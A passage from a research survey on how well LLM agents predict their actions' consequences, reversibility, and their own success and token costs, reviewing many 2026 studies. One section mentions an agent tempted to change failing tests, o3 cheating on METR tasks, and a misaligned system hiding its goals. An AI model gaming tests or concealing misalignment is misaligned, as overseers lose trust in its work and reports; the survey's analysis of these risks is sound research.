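where δ is the error rate it may have and β is the length of the decisive fact in bits. With three stages, ten options at each, a 10% error rate and a fact of 20 bits, this comes to 0.85 × 1,000 = 850 look-ups instead of four. If the agent already knows which records matter, the advantage disappears.

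Look-ups help less with later steps of a plan because they show the environment before any of the planned actions have run. If the first step is to delete a folder, the folder will still appear in every listing, and the model has to account for the deletion when it predicts what step three would do.

### Effects that appear later

The tests so far cover only predictions of an action's immediate result. Suppose an agent deletes a folder from a shared drive because nobody seems to use it. The command prints nothing and the folder disappears, as the agent predicted. At the end of the month, a script that reads from the folder fails. A colleague who kept drafts there has to rewrite them, unless the drive keeps deleted files long enough for someone to restore them. Few tests cover how well models predict delayed effects, effects involving other people, or whether an action can be undone, and the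 existing ones often measure something slightly different.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions of delayed effects, using recorded agent runs from digital office work and simulated household tasks. Seven models received the history up to some point and the agent's next action, and had to predict whether that action, or a particular later one, would break a safety rule, and which rule. The predictions reached up to the sixth action in the office tasks and the third in the household tasks.

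Overall accuracy could be high even when the models missed many of the dangerous cases, which happens easily when most actions are safe. If 10 of 100 actions break a rule and a model flags only three of them, with no false alarms, its accuracy is 93% but it has missed 70% of the violations. The forecasts also got substantially worse further ahead, so a model that did well on the next action wasn't necessarily reliable on later ones.

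Part of this difficulty comes from the agent's behaviour more than the environment, because whether the sixth action breaks a rule depends on what the agent does before then. The model therefore has to forecast that behaviour too. The test counts actions, so it doesn't cover effects like the failed script, which appear long after the agent has finished.

### Effects that involve other people

When other people are active in the same environment, the result of an action also depends on them. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, write this as

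P(o′ | h, a) = Σ P(b | h, a) × P(o′ | h, a, b),

where h is the record of events so far, a is the agent's action, and the sum runs over everything the others might do, b. The first factor is a forecast of other people, and the second is a forecast of what happens once everyone has acted.

The board game Diplomacy lets researchers test the two separately. Seven players write secret orders for their armies and fleets, and all the orders take effect at once. Using records of games between people, Ni and colleagues asked models to predict the next board from either everyone's orders or one player's orders alone. A prediction counted as correct only if the whole board was right.

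| Predictor | Everyone's orders known | Only one player's orders known |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained on past games | 65.1% | 20.8% |
| GPT-6-Sol, with a prompt | 40.5% | 7.5% |
| Assuming that every known order succeeds | 51.1% | 7.7% |
| Assuming that nothing changes | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Knowing the rules was not enough to predict what an action would do. In the phases where units move and fight, the trained model's score fell from 30.8% to 1.8%, no better than assuming that the player's own orders succeed and everyone else does nothing. Larger models and longer histories helped little. Errors accumulated when the models predicted several rounds from their own earlier predictions.

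Scoring the whole board is strict, because one misplaced fleet makes the prediction wrong. A more lenient score that counts units one by one leads to a similar conclusion. Given only one player's orders, the trained model scored 84.3 out of 100, compared with 81.5 for predicting that nothing changes.

Diplomacy is an extreme case because the other players are opponents who hide their plans. Ni and colleagues tested predictions of whether a price on Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, would rise, fall or stay the same within the hour. The trained Qwen3-8B was right 65.5% of the time when it knew the other traders' orders and 60.2% when it didn't. The gap is smaller than in Diplomacy partly because the agent's own large order often moves the price. An office agent may be in a position more like the Polymarket trader's, since colleagues seldom work against it, but neither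 test shows how well it would predict their reactions.

Both tests also measure how other people affect the result, not how the action affects them. *From Interaction to Impact* (2024) comes closer to measuring effects on others. It sorts actions in phone apps by their consequences, including those for other parties, and reports a significant gap in how well the language models of the time understood them. *WebGuard* (2025) had people label 4,939 actions on 193 websites as safe, low-risk or high-risk. Leading models of 2025 predicted the outcome correctly less than 60% of the time and recognized less than 60% of the high-risk actions. Since each action has only one risk label, these scores don't show how often the models overlooked harm to someone else. The scores also predate the models in most of the other tests here.

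### Whether the action can be undone

There is even less evidence on reversibility. Two papers from 2026 classify agents' actions by whether they can be undone. Neither measures how often a model judges this correctly, but both help explain why it is hard to judge.

According to *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), an agent can restore the earlier state exactly only if it has a complete record of that state, it has permission to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has already seen or acted on the change. The command itself doesn't determine whether these conditions hold. Deleting a file, for example, is reversible only if a backup exists, and the agent's context may not show whether one does. Deleting a public message doesn't fully undo posting it if someone has already read it.

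An agent's claim that it can undo an action can also become false after the action. In one of their experiments, an agent edited a file and then someone else edited it too. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original text but erased the other person's work. Merging the versions preserved both sets of edits when they were in separate paragraphs, but someone had to resolve overlapping edits.

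Standard undo commands can also leave traces. Waghmare and Sufi first classed a commit in Git, the version-control system, as exactly reversible. But when they made a commit in the middle of a merge, the documented undo command didn't restore everything. In a database, deleting a table the agent had just created left behind an empty internal table.

Such cases make it hard to write an answer key for a test. Waghmare and Sufi drafted a list of 536 tools that agents use and assigned each a class, from fully harmless to irreversible. When Sufi reviewed a sample of 148 tools, his ratings matched the draft for 75. He rated 67 as harder to undo and six as easier. These figures don't measure accuracy, because Sufi is a co-author and mostly approved ratings that an AI system had suggested. Some of the disagreements came from different assumptions, such as whether an outsider might have noticed the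 change.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores how reversible an action is on a scale from 0 to 1, rather than giving a yes or no. Its program looks for a sequence of steps that would reverse the action and scores each step using a table that people wrote by hand. Cancelling a booking for a fee, for example, scores below 1 because the customer doesn't get all the money back. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, so a single irreversible step brings it to 0. Kang and colleagues measured how well agents completed their tasks with this check in place, but didn't test whether the proposed steps would have restored the earlier state.

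## Does asking about consequences lead to better actions?

Suppose the file-copying agent is about to delete the originals, and its harness asks what the command would do. The answer can save the two uncopied files only if three conditions hold. The harness must ask before the command runs. The agent must predict the result well enough, which here requires finding out that two copies are missing. It must then choose differently because of the answer, for instance by copying those two files first.

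If the question comes in time for 90% of harmful actions, the agent predicts the harm in 80% of those cases, and it changes course in 80% of the cases it predicts, the query prevents

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 58%

of the harmful actions. Accurate predictions alone aren't enough. Most experiments measure only whether the agent completes more tasks, so a disappointing result could come from a failure of any of the three conditions. A few experiments hold one of them fixed.

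### A perfect simulator

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) removed prediction errors by giving agents an exact simulator for four tasks: crossing a frozen lake without falling in, finding the way to a location, moving objects with a robot arm, and pushing boxes onto marked squares in the puzzle game Sokoban. When an agent chose to simulate an action, the software ran it in a copy of the current environment and showed the agent the result, leaving the real environment unchanged.

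They ran nine models without the simulator, with the simulator as an option, and with an instruction to simulate actions before carrying them out:

| Model | Episodes in which it used the optional simulator | Success without simulator | Success with optional simulator | Success with required simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% | 30% |
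| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% | 38% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% | 23% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% | 24% |

The optional simulator helped only the two GPT-5 models, by one or two points, and six of the nine models did worse with it. Llama-4-Maverick used the simulator in almost every episode, and its score fell the most, by eight points. Each model attempted each episode once per condition, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

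Using the simulator rarely isn't necessarily a mistake. On the frozen lake, GPT-5's success rose from 77% to 89%, although it called the simulator in only a fifth of the episodes. Across models, more calls were associated with lower success. Qian and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the agent remains confused and asks again instead of using earlier previews to form a plan. Harder episodes may also prompt more calls, so the correlation doesn't show that the calls reduce success.

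To find out what went wrong, Qian and colleagues had GPT-4o compare runs with and without the simulator and label the main reason for the difference. Its labels matched human ones in about 82% of 60 cases. Some agents replanned after every preview without making progress. Others misread the preview or lost track of the task. Agents also tended to use the simulator to confirm a single guess, and they often discounted a preview that contradicted it. Qian and colleagues suggest that agents simulate several different actions and compare the results.

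Every model did worse when it had to simulate. This is evidence against asking before each action, but part of the drop may come from agents running out of turns. Episodes ended after 15 turns, and a simulated action used up a turn just like a real one. GPT-4o-mini averaged 14.4 turns and 12.3 simulator calls under this instruction, which left about two turns for acting. Qian and colleagues write that the number of steps didn't differ meaningfully between conditions, but in their figures GPT-4o-mini's average rises from 9.3 without the simulator to 14.4. A fairer test would leave simulated actions out of the turn limit, as Kumar and colleagues did with belief queries in ALFWorld.

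The study also excluded Claude and Gemini models because of cost, and none of the nine models it tested is from 2026. Newer agents may use such a tool differently.

### Preparing an alternative

An older design prepares backup actions in case the first one is wrong, without requiring the agent to predict the result. *Devil's Advocate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a web agent built on a 2023 version of GPT-4. After the model proposes an action, the harness adds the words "If your answer above is not correct, instead, the next action should be:". The harness stores the model's replies as backup actions, then runs the original action. The model then judges whether the new page fits the current subtask. If it doesn't, the agent returns to the earlier page and tries a backup.

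In one example, a user wants to know the colours of a picture frame bought in November 2022. The list of past orders shows three from that month but not what they contain. The agent opens one order and keeps the links to the other two as backups. If the first order doesn't include the frame, the agent goes back and opens the next one without making a new plan.

The agent completed 23.5% of the 812 tasks in WebArena, which take place on simulated websites. Wang, Li and colleagues report this as 3.5% better than earlier methods that also worked without examples. The agent also needed 45% fewer trials and plan revisions.

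However, the original action always runs first, so the follow-up question can't prevent it. The method relies on the agent being able to go back, which on most of these websites only requires reloading an earlier address. Opening the wrong order does little harm, but if the agent has emailed the wrong customer or deleted the only copy of a file, the backup action comes too late.

### Showing only confident predictions

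An agent that asks for a prediction may be worse off if the prediction is wrong. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, using a Gemma model and recorded text-game runs. Keeping the task the same, they gave the model no prediction, an unreliable one or a perfect one, and compared its next action with the action in the recording. Perfect predictions made the two match more often than no prediction did, and unreliable ones made them match less often.

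The WorldEvolver system is designed to keep bad predictions away from the agent. After the agent drafts an action, a world model (the same language model with a different prompt) predicts the game's response. The world model can use records of similar actions and short rules that a language model wrote after earlier predictions failed. The agent sees the prediction only if the world model's confidence reaches a threshold, and then it chooses its action again.

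The confidence score is

q = exp[(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n],

where each p is the probability that the model gave to one token of its prediction. This is the geometric mean of the probabilities. For three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, q is about 0.69, so a threshold of 0.7 would hide the prediction.

The score reflects how sure the model was of its wording, not whether the prediction was right. A prediction that passes the filter can also be correct but not useful, such as the prediction that deleting the originals will print nothing.

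Zhang and colleagues tested WorldEvolver on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld with two prompt formats. These are the averages over both formats:

| Model and game | No predictions | All predictions shown | Only confident predictions shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B, ALFWorld | 25.0% | 24.6% | 26.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B, ScienceWorld | 43.3% | 47.8% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, ALFWorld | 49.6% | 44.0% | 48.9% |
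| GPT-5.4-mini, ScienceWorld | 62.8% | 62.2% | 63.3% |

For GPT-5.4-mini, the filter mostly undoes the harm from showing every prediction. The agent's average success rate over both games is 56.2% without predictions, 53.1% with all of them and 56.1% with the filter. The confidence intervals with the filter and without predictions overlap in all four GPT-5.4-mini settings. Gemma benefits more from the filter, mainly on ScienceWorld. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4-mini, the stronger model, can already work out many effects from its own knowledge and the history, so it has less to gain.

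Other kinds of world model hurt performance more. One that predicts several steps ahead lowered GPT-5.4-mini's success rate on ALFWorld from 50.0% to 30.6% in one of the prompt formats.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much prediction quality mattered. When they cleared the system's memory before each run, the share of predictions on ScienceWorld that exactly matched the game's reply fell from 51.6% to 20.7%. In a similar test of the complete agent, success fell by only 1.1 points. The tests differed slightly because the agent in the second test kept its memory across five attempts at each task. The small drop also makes sense because a wrong prediction affects success only if it changes the action and the agent can't recover afterwards.

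The scoring also makes recovery easy, because a task counts as solved if any of the five attempts succeeds. An agent can ruin one attempt and still get full credit. The results therefore provide little evidence about actions that an agent has only one chance to get right.

### Rewarding accurate predictions

WorldEvolver leaves the agent's model unchanged. *WMLLM* (Li, Ran and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the agent to predict the results of its own actions. The main task is to design molecules that score well on five properties, such as how easy they are to make. For each candidate molecule, the agent has to write down the values it expects before an evaluation program returns the actual ones.

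The reward for a candidate is

r = (1 − α) × s + α × (1 − D),

where s is the candidate's score, D is the gap between the predicted and actual values, and α sets how much the prediction counts. With α = 0.2, a score of 0.8 and a gap of 0.3, the reward is 0.64 + 0.14 = 0.78. A whole run receives the reward of its best step. A large α might have a side effect, because the agent could earn more by choosing molecules that are easy to predict instead of ones that are likely to be good.

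Each system could evaluate 3,000 molecules. This table shows the average best score over five runs with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and the standard deviation:

| Version | Best score |
|---|---|
| One round, without predictions | 4.09 ± 0.20 |
| One round, with predictions | 4.15 ± 0.23 |
| Tools and several rounds, without predictions | 4.07 ± 0.11 |
| Tools and several rounds, with predictions | 4.33 ± 0.09 |
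| Complete system, including training | 4.39 ± 0.13 |

In the version with tools, most of the improvement comes from requiring a prediction, before any training. The complete system adds only 0.06, less than the variation between runs. In the one-round version, the older Qwen2.5-7B scored slightly lower with predictions than without them.

Under this prompt, the agent must call the evaluation program immediately after proposing a candidate, even if it forecasts a bad result, so the predictions don't work as warnings. Writing the forecast may make the agent think harder about its candidate's properties, and it can then compare the forecast with the real values to see what it misjudged. This works because a bad molecule uses up only one of the 3,000 evaluations. An agent working on a company's only database can't safely learn by making mistakes.

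In a test outside optimization that Li, Ran and colleagues call preliminary, the method raised success on ALFWorld from 30.0% to 43.6%. So it seems to help with ordinary actions too, at least in a game where mistakes do little harm.

### When a warning is worth its cost

All these experiments count completed tasks or high scores. An operator who wants to use predictions to block harmful actions also has to consider the consequences of allowing a harmful action and of blocking a harmless one.

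In this invented example, an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 2% are harmful. Before each action, the harness asks the agent whether the action would cause harm, and holds it back if the agent answers yes. The agent recognizes 70% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. A harmful action costs $500 to repair, a false alarm costs $20 of someone's time, and each question costs $0.02.

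The query catches 14 of the 20 harmful actions, which saves $7,000. It also raises false alarms on 49 of the 980 safe actions. These false alarms cost $980, and running the query costs another $20. The net saving is $6,000, even though only 14 of the 63 warnings (22%) are correct.

In general, the saving per action is

h × d × L − (1 − h) × f × C − q,

where h is the share of actions that are harmful, d the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate, L the cost of a harmful action, C the cost of a false alarm, and q now the cost of asking. If only 0.1% of the actions were harmful, the same query would lose about 67 cents per action, because the false alarms would cost more than the few prevented accidents saved.

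Asking at the right moments can therefore matter as much as answering well. Suppose 18 of the 20 harmful actions are among the 100 that delete or overwrite something, and the harness asks only before those 100. On average, it catches 12.6 harmful actions and raises 4.1 false alarms, saving a net $6,216. This is slightly more than before, and the harness asks only a tenth as many questions.

A more cautious agent isn't always better. If a stricter prompt raised the detection rate to 95% but the false-alarm rate to 40%, asking before each of the 1,000 actions would save only $1,640.

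The calculation also assumes that the harness enforces every warning. If the agent only reads the warnings and ignores half of them at random, the saving falls to $2,990. The saving can become a loss if the agent mostly ignores the correct warnings. This could happen if it discounts any prediction that contradicts its plan, as some agents in Qian and colleagues' study did.

### Would better self-checking make agents safer?

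People often question their own actions without being prompted. Someone who has written an angry email, for example, may reread it before sending it. This is a metacognitive skill, as is knowing when to double-check a calculation or give up on an approach. With practice, such skills become automatic and hard to notice. People seldom write them down, so language models may learn them less easily from text than they learn grammar or facts.

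One argument for improving these skills in models is that, besides reducing ordinary mistakes, it might make them act more consistently on their values. Suppose a coding agent usually does what its developers intend, but when its program keeps failing the tests, it considers changing the tests. If it first compared this idea with its instructions, it might see the conflict and drop the idea. The same kind of check could also catch a new goal that the agent wouldn't endorse on reflection, before the agent saves it to its long-term memory.

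METR's questions to o3 offer limited support for the idea that asking about consequences leads to better actions. When asked, o3 recognized its cheating on one task but not on some others, so asking at the right time might have caught only some of the cheating. METR didn't test whether asking earlier would have changed what o3 did.

The argument also assumes that the system's values are already good enough and that its bad actions are mostly lapses. Better self-checking doesn't give a system good values. A misaligned system, whose goals conflict with what its developers want, might use the same skills to become more consistently misaligned and to hide the problem better, and it would be more capable in general. Current models' stated values are so inconsistent that it isn't clear what it would mean for one to endorse an action.

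The argument also assumes that models lack these skills, and some evidence supports this. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) compared 192,000 pieces of reasoning from 18 models with 1,346 records of people thinking aloud. They looked for 28 elements of reasoning, such as checking a single step or judging whether the whole approach is on track. The models used nearly all of these elements but differed from people in when they used them. Models most often began to build a solution before describing the problem. In both groups, successful reasoning started with the problem's important features and constraints.

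On loosely defined problems, the models monitored themselves less than people did. When people went wrong, their reasoning became less coherent and they commented more on what they knew and could do, while the models' reasoning stayed highly coherent even when it was wrong. So a well-organized explanation of what an action will do is weak evidence that the explanation is right. The comparison covers only what people said and what models wrote, neither of which is a complete record of their thinking.

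Li, Kargupta and colleagues then turned the patterns they found in successful reasoning into instructions. For a dilemma, the model had to identify the conflicting values, list possible resolutions, and ask what would follow from each. The last step is much like a consequence query, but about a written problem. With such instructions, the strongest models gained 9.7 percentage points on loosely defined problems and 18.8 points on dilemmas.

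Weaker models lost accuracy with the instructions. This seems to conflict with WorldEvolver, where the weaker model benefited more. The difference may arise because WorldEvolver gives the agent information about what happened after similar actions, whereas a list of reasoning steps leaves the model to work everything out itself. A weak model may not be able to carry out the steps well, and the instructions may keep it from using a simpler approach that would have worked.

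## Can an agent predict its own success and its own behaviour?

A consequence query is about one action, but an operator may want a broader forecast before handing over a long task. The operator can ask the agent whether it will succeed, which depends on everything it does during the task, and how much time or effort the attempt will take, whether or not it succeeds. The operator can also ask what the agent would do in a particular situation, such as whether it would ask for permission before deleting the originals.

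An agent may answer one of these questions well and another badly. It could correctly predict that it will succeed in copying 40 files, but not whether this will take ten commands or a hundred. All three answers depend partly on how the environment responds, which agents often predict badly.

### Calibration and discrimination

If an agent gives itself a 70% chance of success and then fails, the forecast may still have been reasonable, so researchers score many forecasts together. Forecasts are calibrated if they match how often the agent succeeds. For example, it should complete about 70% of the tasks it gave a 70% chance. Forecasts discriminate if the agent gives higher chances to the tasks it completes than to those it fails.

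Suppose an agent succeeds on four of ten tasks, and two forecasters predict the results:

| | Forecast for each of the 4 successes | Forecast for each of the 6 failures | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Forecaster B | 95% | 85% | 89% |

Forecaster B is more useful than Forecaster A to an operator choosing which tasks to hand over, even though A is perfectly calibrated and B is far too optimistic. An operator who knows B's record can hand over only the tasks to which B gives more than a 90% chance of success, but no such cutoff would make A's forecasts useful.

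The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, which Advani used to score the judge models. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Four successes and six failures make 24 pairs. B ranks every pair correctly and scores 1, while A ties on every pair and scores 0.5, the same as random guessing. If B had given one of the successes only 80%, it would have ranked 18 of the 24 pairs correctly and scored 0.75.

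The Brier score, which Singh and colleagues used for their belief model, combines the two qualities into one number. Lower is better, so A (0.24) scores better than B (0.43), even though B is the more useful forecaster.

### Before, during and after a coding task

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark whose tasks require changing several files in an existing software project. A separate instance of the same model estimated the agent's chance of success. It could read the project's files but not run any code. Before the run, it was given only the task. During the run, it also read what the agent had done so far, and afterwards it reviewed the finished change. In one version of the review, it was prompted to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

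| Average forecast | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| After 25% of the steps | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| After 50% | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| After 75% | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Review of the finished change | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Review that looks for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

The average forecasts were all too high, except for Claude's late in the run. Serious overestimates were also much more common than serious underestimates. The predicted chance of success was 70% or higher in 62% of the forecasts for failed tasks, but below 30% in only 11% of the forecasts for successful tasks.

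The average forecasts get closer to the actual success rate as the run goes on, but this doesn't mean that they distinguish failed runs from successful ones. Claude's forecasts fell in 97% of runs and GPT's in 71%, but they were still about as high in failed runs as in successful ones. Halfway through, Claude's average was only ten points too high, but its AUROC was 0.52, so it was close to forecaster A. Gemini's AUROC improved from 0.49 to 0.64, although its average was still 45 points too high three quarters of the way through.

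Reviewing the finished change didn't improve the predictions either. AUROC was 0.62 for GPT, 0.53 for Gemini and 0.64 for Claude before the run, and 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55 after an ordinary review. With 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change makes the reviewer more confident and draws its attention away from how hard the task is.

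In one task, the agent had to make a library website return an extra identifier for each book. Its one-line addition failed. The ordinary reviewer had thought the addition was sensible and given it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer that looked for bugs had given it 25%, because it noticed that a later step would still leave the identifier out.

That prompt improved calibration for all three models, but it lowered GPT's forecasts by about the same amount for successes (11 points) and failures (12 points). A standard statistical correction of GPT's ordinary forecasts brought them closer to the actual success rates than the prompt did. Claude and Gemini lowered their forecasts more for failures, as a useful review should, but these differences weren't statistically significant.

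This study used a forecaster separate from the agent doing the work. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked the working agent itself, after every tool call, to predict whether it would succeed. They tested ten OpenAI and Anthropic models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark of the same kind. All ten were overconfident, and only GPT-4o, the weakest, became much less overconfident as it worked. Models that reason at length before answering were no better at predicting their success than the others.

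The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident during the task, whereas the forecasts for Claude Opus 4.5 in the other study fell sharply. The difference might come from the models, the tasks or the wording of the question, but neither study tests these explanations. The other study prompted an outside reader to consider whether the agent seemed confused, which may have lowered the forecasts.

The Sonnet models' forecasts of success rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and slowly on the rest. Their AUROC therefore improved at first, then fell below its starting point as their confidence caught up on the tasks they would fail. An operator who wanted to stop failing runs would have got more useful forecasts by asking early than late. Both studies predate the models of mid-2026, which may forecast better or worse.

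### When the forecast decides whether to try

Barkan and colleagues also tested what models do with their forecasts. They offered each model nine contracts in a row for short programming tasks. The model earned $1 if it accepted and succeeded, lost $1 if it accepted and failed, and could decline. If its chance of success is p, a contract is worth on average

p × $1 − (1 − p) × $1 = (2p − 1) × $1,

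so it should accept when p is above 50%. The tasks were ones that the model could solve half the time, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average.

Each model received the results of its earlier contracts. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half of the contracts, and its profit rose, although its AUROC did not. Its forecasts had already separated successes from failures to some extent, but it had been accepting most of the tasks. Forecaster B would have the same problem. It would accept all ten tasks and lose $2, but if it accepted only those with forecasts above 90%, it would earn $4 with the same forecasts.

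The models' decisions were roughly rational given the forecasts they stated, so their losses came mainly from overconfidence. This is some evidence that the stated forecasts reflect what guides the decisions. The evidence would be stronger if Barkan and colleagues had changed a forecast and seen the decision change with it.

Valiente and Pilly (2024), in *Metacognition for Unknown Situations and Environments (MUSE)*, describe an agent that estimates its own competence at a task and chooses its strategy accordingly. One version, for a simulated robot, learns from past attempts to predict whether it will complete the task and in which fifth of the allowed time. It then adjusts its actions to make predicted success more likely, instead of just following its learned behaviour. Another version uses a language model. They report that both versions handled unfamiliar tasks better than earlier agents.

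### Learning which tasks will fail

An agent can also learn to forecast from its own results. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small Qwen model on ALFWorld, the text game set in a simulated home. With each action, the agent wrote a number c for its chance of completing the task. At the end of the run, every number earned a reward of

1 − (c − Y)²,

where Y is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it failed. If the true chance is p, the average reward is

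1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²,

which is highest when c equals p, so the agent gains nothing by exaggerating.

Hathidara tested four variants of this reward. The average gap between the forecasts and the actual success rate, measured over groups of similar forecasts, fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. However, much of this improvement came from the agent lowering its forecasts overall, from an average of 48% to between 8% and 16%. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful runs, so an agent that forecast 5.7% every time would also have closed the gap.

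Discrimination also improved, with AUROC over the first three steps of each run rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Hathidara focused on these early steps because failed runs tend to last longer, so a late step probably belongs to a failure. A program that lowered its forecast by a fixed amount at every step, without reading anything, scored at least as well as the trained agents over whole runs, but no better than chance over the first three steps.

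Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task to find out what the agent had learned. The trained agent was no better than before at telling them apart. It had learned to recognize tasks that it usually fails, but not to tell whether the current attempt was going wrong. That helps an operator decide which tasks to hand over, but not when to interrupt one. On TextWorld, another text game, the agent did get better at telling successful and failed attempts apart, but only in the first few steps.

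### How many tokens will it take?

Effort is hard to predict partly because the same agent can approach the same task in very different ways. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of 500 programming tasks. The most expensive run typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many.

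Each model also looked around the project and estimated its token use before starting the task. The correlation between estimated and actual use was at most 0.39, where 1 would be perfect, and every model tended to guess too low. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 spent more than twice as much on the estimate as on the task, while GPT-5.2 spent less than 6% as much.

Most models did worst on input tokens, the text that the model reads. One reason may be that an agent rereads its growing context at every call. If each call adds 2,000 tokens, then 20 calls read

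2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 420,000 tokens,

and 40 calls read 1,640,000. An agent that expects 20 calls and needs 40 would underestimate its input by a factor of almost four.

Models often misjudge how many more tokens they need, even when a task is under way. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replayed recorded runs to the models that had produced them. After each turn, the model saw how many tokens it had used and either estimated a range for how many more it needed or answered that the task was impossible. On SWE-bench, GPT-5.2 Instant gave the best ranges, but they contained the true figure only 44% of the time in successful runs. Claude Opus 4.7 solved more tasks, but its ranges contained the true figure only 30% of the time.

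Across five models and four environments, underestimates always outnumbered overestimates. In runs that eventually failed, the models still rated the task as feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

Even so, stopping a run when the model answered "impossible" saved 28–64% of the tokens in failed runs. It also lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because the model sometimes answered "impossible" on a task it would have completed. Although the warnings usually came late, the rule stops a run at the first "impossible", so an occasional early one can add to the savings.

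An ordinary statistical program can do better than the agent during a run. Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *TokenCast*, trained one on records of earlier runs and compared it with the agent's own estimates. For GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified, these were the average errors:

| Forecast | Agent's own estimate | TokenCast |
|---|---|---|
| Total tokens, before the task | 152,000 | 144,000 |
| Remaining tokens, updated during the task | 126,000 | 80,000 |

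The agent does nearly as well as the program at the start, when there is little to go on besides the task description. Later, the program makes better use of the growing record. It needs no further model calls, but it does need records of past runs to learn from. The agent was also too sure of its estimates. On a set of repeated tasks, the ranges it gave before starting were supposed to contain the true figure 90% of the time but did so only 52.7% of the time, compared with 82.0% for the program's ranges.

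None of these three studies covers predictions of how many minutes a task will take. Token counts are a poor substitute for time, because an agent may use very few tokens while it waits an hour for a test suite. The context also shows how much time has passed only if it includes clock readings.

"How much context do I have left?" is easier to answer because the harness can count the tokens in the context and insert the answer. But the agent must again forecast whether the rest of the task will fit. If it underestimates its token use, it may start a long step just before compaction replaces the details it needs.

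### Testing confidence without asking for it

When asked for its chance of success, a model may write "80%" because people often write such numbers about similar tasks, not because it has any information about itself. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) avoids this problem by never asking for a number. Its experiments adapt methods from animal research, in which the subject can skip a trial if it is unsure.

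In the Delegate Game, a model first answers a set of difficult questions alone, to establish which ones it gets right. It then sees the questions again in a new context and can either answer each one or pass it to a teammate. The context shows how well the teammate did on 50 other questions. The aim is for the team to get as many right as possible, so the model should answer the questions it knows and pass the rest to the teammate.

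A model could do fairly well just by passing on questions that look hard, which requires no knowledge of itself. Ackerman therefore controlled statistically for each question's topic, length and share of non-letter characters, and for either the type of answer or a human difficulty rating. For some models, the controls also included the model's own guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer.

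With these controls, many models were still more likely to keep questions they had answered correctly on their own. The effect was weak, with a correlation that never exceeded 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions.

For some models, researchers can also see the probability assigned to each answer option. An even spread, such as 25% for each of four options, indicates uncertainty. The correlation between the evenness of the spread and the decision to pass reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. Ackerman takes this as evidence of an internal confidence signal that the model can use.

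Surface cues often influenced the decisions as much as this signal did, sometimes in the wrong direction. Several models were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at them. A model's answers also changed between the first test and the game nearly 30% of the time, so its first result imperfectly predicts what it would get right later. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet delegated well enough for the team to beat its better member, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the question sets.

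Liu and colleagues report that researchers disagree about such results. Some studies find behaviour that resembles metacognition, while others conclude that models are far from judging confidence effectively. Ackerman's results fit both descriptions, since the signal seems to exist but is too weak to improve most decisions.

### Anticipating its own answer

A model can be unsure whether it will be right and still know what it would answer. Binder and colleagues (*Looking Inward*, 2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour, and trained other models to predict that same behaviour. The first models predicted their own behaviour better than the other models did. If the training examples were the only source of information, the other models should have done equally well. Researchers still dispute whether this advantage means that a model has privileged access to its own states.

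Ackerman's second experiment, the Second Chance Game, uses no such training. The model sees a multiple-choice or short-answer question that it answered in an earlier test, but with its answer removed. The prompt tells it, truthfully or not, that its answer was wrong and that it must choose a different one. To follow this instruction reliably, the model has to work out what it would have answered and avoid it.

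Models sometimes change their answers for no better reason than a new prompt. In a control version, the prompt instead told the model that its response "was lost in transmission" and asked it to choose again. The score is

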